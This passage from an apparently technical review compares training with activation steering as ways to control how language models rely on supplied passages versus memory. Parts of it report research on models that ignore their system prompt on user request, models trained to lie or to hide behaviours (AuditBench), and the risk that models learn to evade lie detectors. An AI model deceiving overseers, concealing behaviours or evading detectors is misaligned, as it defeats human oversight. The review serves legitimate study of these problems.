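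1. The model answers the question several times without the passage.
2. It answers several times with the passage.
3. The program takes the answers from step 1 and calculates how probable the model finds them when the passage is in the prompt.
4. It gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the true answer and 0 if not, and compares the two groups.

Suppose the passage is false, two remembered answers are right and two answers from the passage are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the remembered answers get +1 and the others get −1. The update makes the remembered answer more probable even with the false passage in the context. If the passage is right and memory is wrong, the signs are reversed. The program then multiplies the remembered answers' negative values by a factor between 0.01 and 1, so that the model keeps using its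 memory. In one run this factor fell to 0.01 within eight steps, so the training hardly penalised wrong memories. To keep the model using good passages, the program also compares answers from the passage with one another to assign a second bonus.

Step 3 contributes most to the method's score. In one part of ConFiQA, on questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer correctly on its own but whose passage was false, the full method scored 79.6%. Removing the training on question-only answers lowered the score to 75.8%, and also removing step 3 lowered it to 46.5%.

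### Whether training can improve both skills

The researchers tested the same models with right, false and irrelevant passages. The training data for ConFiQA contained equal numbers of right and false passages, and an answer counted as correct only if it was true. The table shows accuracy in percent. For right and false passages, this is the average over ConFiQA's three parts. The irrelevant passages accompany questions from a Chinese pharmacist examination.

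| Model and method | Right passages | False passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no passage | 28.0 | 28.0 | 64.5 |
| With passage, untrained | 68.8 | 10.9 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.8 | 22.6 | 66.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3 | 24.2 | 66.5 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no passage | 31.8 | 32.5 | 43.3 |
| With passage, untrained | 67.8 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
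| Fine-tuning | 75.3 | 38.0 | 47.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.1 | 38.8 | 47.6 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 78.0 | 47.0 | 49.6 |

All three kinds of training improved every column over the untrained model. This is encouraging because Pham Van and Tran found no existing method that did well on both correct and false contexts, although their test was different. The two skills are not strictly opposed if the training data contain both kinds of passage and the reward depends on the truth.

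Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, though, Knowledgeable-R1 loses some accuracy on correct passages and gains more on false ones. With Qwen, it loses 1.2 points and gains 12.7, so it is more accurate overall unless more than about 92% of the passages are correct. With Llama, it loses 2.1 and gains 8.2, and the threshold is about 79%. Giving more weight to answers from the passage during training can remove the loss. On the ConFiQA questions with several false facts, Qwen trained this way scored 78.0% with correct passages and 32.7% with false ones, compared with 77.4% and 19.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

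The advantage depends heavily on how often false passages appear in training. The next table shows Qwen's percent accuracy on multi-step questions, first with correct passages and then with false ones.

| False passages in training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.6 / 26.9 | 75.1 / 43.9 |
| 25% | 74.9 / 20.0 | 73.8 / 29.3 |
| 1% | 73.6 / 14.3 | 72.1 / 17.3 |

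The researchers argue that the gain in the last row proves that the model has learned to recognise unreliable text, rather than just learning that passages are often wrong. But the gain on false passages has shrunk from 17 points to 3. In a collection where 99% of passages are right, the model from the last row would do slightly worse overall than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer would also have to add far more false passages to the training data than are likely to appear in use.

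The results with false passages are also harder to interpret because Qwen wasn't simply ignoring the passage. After training, it answered 36.7% of these multi-step questions correctly with no passage and 43.9% with a false one. Much of a false passage can be true, and the true part may help with the other steps. The model may also have learned to recognise how ConFiQA's false passages are written. When the researchers increased the number of misleading passages from one to eight, accuracy fell only to 40.1%, but those passages came from the benchmark, not from someone trying to defeat the model.

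### Reliance that fades and skills that don't transfer

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on many kinds of request, some with supplied text. This should make the model rely more on that text. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that this reliance rises at first, then falls as training continues.

They trace the fall to examples whose context repeats something the model already knows. On such an example, the model can reduce its loss either by reading the context or by recalling the fact more strongly. Early in training, the largest errors come from examples that the model can answer only from the context, so those examples dominate the updates and teach it to read the context. Once the model handles those examples well, more of each update comes from examples where recall also works, and recall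 grows stronger.

Later results suggest that the decline isn't inevitable. In CTRL-RAG, the gap between accuracy with and without documents grew by six points during training, probably because answers that didn't depend on a document earned no reward. Huang, Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned models also relied far more on context than the original model did. Most of the recent models that Jeripity Venkata tested almost always followed a lone false sentence, so instruction tuning has not taught them to ignore supplied text. None of these studies repeated the original experiment, which measured how context reliance changed during general instruction tuning.

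Skills learned on one set of questions transfer unevenly to others. After training on HotpotQA, Knowledgeable-R1 beat ordinary reinforcement learning on 2Wiki by about four points with both Qwen and Llama. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, it was only 0.3 points ahead with Qwen and 1.9 points behind with Llama. When passages contradicted one another, it was one point ahead with Qwen and three points behind with Llama, although the paper's text reverses the Llama figures and reports a win. CTRL-RAG transferred better. After training on questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B improved from 77.2% to 79.8% on biomedical questions with its reasoning mode on.

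### Combining training with suppressed FFNs

*ParamMute* (NeurIPS 2025) switches off some of a model's feed-forward networks to weaken its parametric memory, then trains the model to work without them.

To find the right ones, Huang, Liu and colleagues collected answers from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct that agreed with a passage and answers that contradicted it. For each layer, they measured the share of the FFN's neurons that were active, averaged over the tokens of an answer. They then calculated

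ΔR = (average share for unfaithful answers) − (average share for faithful answers).

The difference was small in most of the 32 layers but consistently positive in layers 20 to 29. ParamMute takes the eight layers with the largest difference and multiplies their FFN activations by λ. The researchers set λ to 0, so these FFNs add nothing to the hidden state.

Switching off the FFNs made the unfaithful answers less probable, which is evidence that the FFNs help produce them. The effect on faithful answers is less clear, because the preprint describes it once as a possible improvement and once as a mild deterioration.

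The training that follows gives equal weight to two losses. With y for the right answer, q for the question and c for the passage, they are

- L₁ = −log P(y | q, c)
- L₂ = max(0, γ − log P(y | q, c) + log P(y | q)).

L₁ is ordinary fine-tuning. L₂ penalises the model unless the passage raises the log-probability of the right answer by at least a margin γ. For example, with γ = 1, probabilities of 0.6 with the passage and 0.3 without it give a penalty of 1 − ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.31. If the probability without the passage falls to 0.1, the penalty is zero. Training can therefore reduce L₂ by making the right answer less probable without the passage, as well as by making it more probable with the passage.

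The researchers tested the result on ConFiQA and on CoFaithfulQA, their own set of real questions where the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. The table gives average percentages.

| Method | CoFaithfulQA, passage's answer | CoFaithfulQA, remembered answer | ConFiQA, passage's answer | ConFiQA, remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.4 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
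| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 71.0 | 9.7 |
| Context-DPO | 65.6 | 7.0 | 66.3 | 9.6 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 69.8 | 8.6 |

The paper's main gains, 6.17% on CoFaithfulQA and 54.63% on ConFiQA, are percentage points over the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning improves on that model by 4.4 and 51.9 points, so most of the improvement doesn't require ParamMute. KAFT did slightly better than ParamMute at producing the passage's answer on ConFiQA. ParamMute answered from memory least often on both tests, which is its clearest advantage.

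Testing ParamMute's two parts separately on CoFaithfulQA gave a similar result. The model gave the passage's answer 69.47% of the time with training alone, 68.57% with suppression alone, and 69.54% with both. Each part therefore achieves most of the gain alone, and combining them adds very little. Suppression did lower the share of remembered answers from 7.0% to 6.2%. The choice of layers matters mainly because a bad choice does harm. Switching off randomly chosen FFNs reduced the passage's answers to 67.65%, which is worse than switching off none.

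ParamMute has largely lost the ability to answer these questions from memory, judging by the perplexity of the right answer. Without a passage, perplexity rose from 28 in the original model to 262 with suppression alone, and it was too high to plot with the full method. With a passage, it rose from 7.4 to 46.9 with suppression alone but was only 1.6 with the full method, so the training more than reversed the harm from suppression. Neither benchmark penalises the loss of memory, because the passage is right in CoFaithfulQA and its false answer counts as correct in ConFiQA. In a real system, the model would have little to fall back on when retrieval failed or returned a false passage.

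## Whether training will displace control of internal mechanisms

Switching off FFNs added almost nothing to what ParamMute's training achieved alone. If that holds generally, developers can train a model to use its documents well and won't need to change its heads or hidden states while it runs. The argument for this outcome has five premises:

1. Training can teach a model to choose between passage and memory separately for each input.
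2. It doesn't require a new search for heads or directions after every release.
3. It adds no work at run time.
4. It reaches customers who have no access to the weights.
5. It beats steering in direct comparisons.

The papers cited for these premises don't combine them into an argument about grounding. Several are about other behaviours, such as mentioning a topic or admitting a mistake, so their findings may not apply to how a model uses supplied text.

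### Choosing separately for each input

The claim about separate choices is an inference from results such as Knowledgeable-R1's, where training improved accuracy on both correct and false passages. A steering vector of constant strength pushes the model the same way on every input. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) shows the drawback of this for a related decision, whether to call a tool such as a search engine or answer from what the model already knows.

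They took 20 example questions from each of three domains and recorded the hidden state whenever the model began a new step. They computed the vector by subtracting the average state at the start of a tool call from the average state at the start of a reasoning step. Adding this vector should reduce tool calls, and removing the hidden state's component along it should increase them. The table shows tool calls per question and percent accuracy on questions that need up-to-date information.

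| Model | Unsteered | Steered against tools | Steered towards tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.05 calls, 56% | 1.50 calls, 45% | 3.87 calls, 44% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.19 calls, 59% | 1.20 calls, 47% | 1.87 calls, 45% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.08 calls, 63% | 1.90 calls, 49% | 2.99 calls, 48% |

Steering in either direction lowered accuracy in all five models tested, including on maths questions, though usually by less there. The steering seems to have overridden decisions about tool calls that were already tolerable. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points while calling tools as often as before. Some of the loss is probably damage from the steering itself.

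Steering can also depend on the input. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a classifier to separate hidden states from honest and dishonest answers, which gave them a direction v of length 1 and a threshold m. For each token they calculate ρ = vᵀh. If ρ is at least m, the hidden state stays as it is. Otherwise it becomes

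h′ = h + (s − ρ)v,

where s is a value typical of honest answers. This is the operation Minder and colleagues used to set a value along a direction, with a condition attached. If m = 1 and s = 4, a token at ρ = −2 moves by 6 and a token at ρ = 2 doesn't move.

Ordinary text sometimes meets the condition too. In Llama-3.3-70B, many tokens from neutral questions fell near or below the honesty threshold, and the method lowered the model's general performance. A gentler version, which moves each token in proportion to its distance below the threshold, preserved more of that performance.

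SPARK's gates also respond to the input. They are learned through training and control internal activity, so the premise counts against fixed vectors, not internal control in general. Training also can't supply information that the input lacks. Knowledgeable-R1's advantage on false passages shrank when such passages were rare in its training data.

### Repeating the work after each release

The evidence that internal controls need more upkeep is that heads transfer poorly and that Minder and colleagues had to learn a new direction for each model family. Chen and colleagues likewise tried every layer in each of their five models. The best layer was always between 45% and 60% of the way through the model, which could shorten later searches. Minder and colleagues steered Llama at layer 16 of 32, which fits this range, but Herbster and colleagues got their best honesty results around layer 26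 of 80, which is earlier than this range.

But fine-tuning has to start again with a new model too. Developers can reuse both the training data and the contrasting prompts behind a steering vector. Steering also needs fewer examples. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios, while Anthropic's researchers generated about 10,000 system prompts for their honesty fine-tuning.

Training saves work for the company that develops the model, because it trains every new version anyway and can add grounding examples to the training data. A company that downloads an open-weight model and dislikes how it treats documents has to do extra work whether it fine-tunes the model or controls its internal mechanisms. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), finding good settings for each pairing of a method with a training objective took 72 trial runs on smaller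 models and 168 on larger ones, for both fine-tuning and steering vectors.

A direction may also still work after a model is trained further. Herbster and colleagues extracted theirs from the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a copy fine-tuned on risky financial data. Such narrow training can cause bad behaviour on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning lowered the model's honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, which measures whether models under pressure say things they believe are false, and steering with the direction raised it to 79.4%.

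A company that often fine-tunes the same model could therefore keep using one direction found in a version it trusts. Minder and colleagues' direction also worked across versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Both cases involve closely related models, and neither is evidence that a direction will work in the next generation of models.

### Run-time cost and access

Wu, Yu and colleagues make the point about run-time cost for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, the layer computes

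xW + α·xAB = x(W + αAB).

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 4 contain 32,768 in total. After training, the operator can add αAB to W once, and the model then runs at its original speed.

This becomes impractical when one copy of the model has to serve many customers with different adapters. Wu and colleagues note that swapping adapters during use adds computation.

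Steering along one direction adds very little computation, so run-time is a poor argument against it. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and setting the value along one direction in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes about 16,000, or one part in a million. Run-time is a good argument against JuICE, which roughly doubles the computation by running the model a second time.

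A stronger reason to expect training to displace internal control is that customers can't steer a closed model, as Herbster and colleagues acknowledge, but they automatically get whatever the company has trained into it.

Customers train and prompt closed models instead of steering them because they lack access to the internals. The developer has full access and could offer context reliance as a setting that it applies on request, so access gives it no reason to avoid steering. Customers also have no say in how the developer balanced supplied passages against the model's memory, except through the prompt.

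An operator can change a steering vector for each request and switch it off afterwards. An adapter is also reversible if the operator keeps it separate from the model's weights. A prompt is easier to change than either, and in Minder and colleagues' fine-tuned model it also worked better than steering along the direction (95% against 83%). A vector's advantage over a prompt is that it isn't text, so other text in the conversation can't simply override it.

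### AxBench and its replies

The largest general comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to make two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, work a given concept into answers to unrelated requests. One example is the Golden Gate Bridge. For each set of 500 concepts, a language model wrote training examples, 144 per concept. A second model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The total is the harmonic mean of the three,

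3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is 0 if any of them is 0. An answer that drops everything to talk about the bridge therefore scores nothing.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of average hidden states | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

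Prompting performed best, and fine-tuning came second. This result is compatible with the premise that training is best, because prompting also depends on training. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that the model's original training taught it to follow instructions. The paper mentions this because it can make the comparison seem unfair to steering. For the question of displacement, it is the main point, since a developer who has trained a model to follow instructions has already given every customer a control that works.

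Fine-tuning's lead over internal control is less clear than it looks in the table. *AxBench* counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, but LoReFT is a trained intervention, because it adds a learned correction to the hidden states of the prompt's tokens and leaves the weights unchanged. Without LoReFT, the gap between LoRA and the best single direction is 0.07 points. The plain difference of averages, which is similar to how ContextFocus and Lou and colleagues obtain their vectors, did far worse.

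Wu, Yu and colleagues narrowed the gap by training the vector on preferences. Let y_c be an answer that contains the concept and y an ordinary answer, with |y_c| and |y| their lengths in tokens. With the vector added to the hidden state, training minimises

−log σ(Δ), with Δ = β·log P(y_c)/|y_c| − log P(y)/|y|.

The factor β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds y_c unlikely. A second term trains the reverse, so that the ordinary answer wins when the operator removes the direction. The table compares the result with prompting and with LoRA trained on the same objective. (The researchers used a modified test for the two larger models, so scores are comparable only within a column.)

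| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

Here a single steering vector outperforms LoRA, which changes the weights, in all three models. The researchers suspect that a longer hyperparameter search would have helped LoRA, so the result doesn't establish that steering is better, but it does show that *AxBench* didn't settle which method performs better.

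The same team tested how well a vector holds up when a user tries to override the operator. They trained vectors on 20 rules that a system prompt might contain, then had users tell the model to ignore its system prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, the vector scored 0.870, while the written rule scored 0.427 when placed before the user's message and 0.171 when placed after it. Larger models are better at following instructions, including instructions to ignore earlier ones, and all three scores were lower in the 27B model, at 0.734 for the vector and 0.275 and 0.135 for the written rule.

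This is the best evidence that steering might have an advantage in grounding, where an operator's rule to answer only from the documents has to hold regardless of what the user writes or the documents contain. But the attacks targeted the system prompt, so they naturally hurt it more than the vector. In a separate test of suppressing concepts, without attacks on the system prompt, the prompt did better than the vector (1.297 against 1.035 in the 12B model).

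Jørgensen and Hansen defend sparse autoencoders, which ranked near the bottom in *AxBench*. They suspected that many features were mislabelled, because a language model had written the labels. They relabelled features by checking which were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering Gemma 2 9B with the relabelled features worked about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA but worse than prompting.

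The procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag in each forum. Its results show that some concepts have a feature that steers well, but they are little help to an operator whose concept has no such feature.

In all of these tests, the model has to bring up a topic, which is a different task from choosing between a passage and its memory. The closest comparison for that choice is the one for ContextFocus, in which fine-tuning with a rewritten prompt did better than steering.

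### Comparisons on honesty

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), alignment researchers at Anthropic, report a similar ranking for honesty in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They used five settings in which a Claude model states things it appears to know are false. In three of them, they had trained the model to do this. To make the model honest, they allowed training only on general examples in which a model answers honestly although its prompt encourages deception, not on the test questions.

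This fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt raised it to 65%. Steering helped, but less than simple prompting and fine-tuning did. Wang and colleagues tested steering with only one pair of contrasting examples, one middle layer and a few strengths, and they say that methods that did badly might do better with dedicated work.

Herbster and colleagues did some of that work. With 50 scenarios and a search over layers, they raised the MASK honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2%, cutting dishonest answers by 60%. They put the reduction from steering in the 2025 study at 15%. Although the two studies used different models, the result is good evidence that the 2025 study underrated steering. It is not evidence that steering beats training, because the main comparison is with an unsteered model, not a fine-tuned one.

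A later study, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), avoids models that researchers trained to lie. It tests two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, on which the models usually give false answers but occasionally true ones. The methods that most reliably increased true answers were putting truthful sample answers in the prompt, leaving out the usual chat formatting, and fine-tuning on general honesty data. Steering, with the layer and strength chosen on separate questions, was less reliable. No method removed all the falsehoods. The two studies share an author, Samuel Marks, so they are not fully independent.

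Training also has trouble with unfamiliar cases. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to recognise lies. On kinds of lie that weren't in the training data, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them.

Honesty also differs from grounding, since a faithful summary may have to repeat claims that contradict what the model learned in training. The honesty studies support a general expectation that training will do well, but they can't replace a test with documents.

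### Interpretability as a guide to training and a check on it

Researchers who work on internal mechanisms make fairly modest claims about steering's usefulness in products. *AxBench* concluded in 2025 that steering was still far behind prompting and fine-tuning but had room to improve. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, which makes it "less useful in production". They value it as an experiment because changing a feature and watching the output tests whether the feature's label is right.

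Wang and colleagues add that probing and steering have already been useful in audits of frontier models, in which researchers look for hidden faults before release. Herbster and colleagues go further and propose a conditional vector that stays on permanently as a safety net, though they also recommend it for audits.

Directions are often better at detecting than at controlling. In *AxBench*, the difference of average hidden states scored only 0.239 for steering but detected concepts in text with an average AUC of 0.942, slightly above prompting's 0.929. Russinovich found the same pattern with injected instructions. A developer might therefore use a direction to monitor a trained model even if that direction would be useless for steering it.

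Knowledge of mechanisms could also guide the training itself, but the results so far, including ParamMute's, are weak. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on honest answers while steering it towards dishonesty, so that it would learn to compensate and be especially honest once the steering stopped, but this worked no better than a prompt. If an internal lie detector is used as a training signal, there is a further risk that the model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest, as *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* describes.

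Checking the results of training is more promising. AuditBench is a set of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and not to disclose it. An automated investigator found the behaviour in 80% to 90% of cases when it could steer the model with Herbster and colleagues' direction, compared with about 40% with the original benchmark's steering tool. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, a single sparse-autoencoder feature that seemed to mark the correct multiple-choice answer identified every lie.

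Internal checks may add less for grounding, because external tests, such as VERITAS's judge model and CTRL-RAG's removal of documents, already catch many failures. An internal check would have to detect something these tests miss, such as a model that recites the passage correctly in testing but uses a different mechanism when the passage is long.

### Three claims that need different evidence

In practice, developers will very likely use training more than internal control. They already train their models, and their customers can only write prompts, which work because of that training. Wang and colleagues say that their honesty fine-tuning "resembles practices already used at Anthropic", and OpenAI's researchers chose training to implement the instruction hierarchy. Neither fact shows what developers do for grounding, and outsiders can't tell from a model's answers whether a steering vector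 is active. This prediction would be wrong if large developers began to offer a run-time setting for how much a model relies on context and most document-based systems came to depend on it.

Whether training works better is less certain. The evidence favours training combined with a good prompt over steering alone, but the results with larger Gemma models show that not every kind of fine-tuning beats every kind of steering vector. To overturn the claim that training with a good prompt works better, an experiment would have to give both methods the same model, data and effort, test them with true and false passages, and score their responses against the correct answers. It would also have to include new topics and an attacker who adapts. Internal control would then have to beat the fine-tuned model with its best prompt.

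The claim that interpretability adds nothing to training is the easiest to refute, because a single good counterexample is enough. AuditBench comes close to providing one for hidden behaviours in general. For grounding, a counterexample could be a training run that uses knowledge of particular heads or layers and clearly beats the same run with randomly chosen ones, on both true and false passages. It could also be an internal check that exposes a grounding fault before any behavioural test does.
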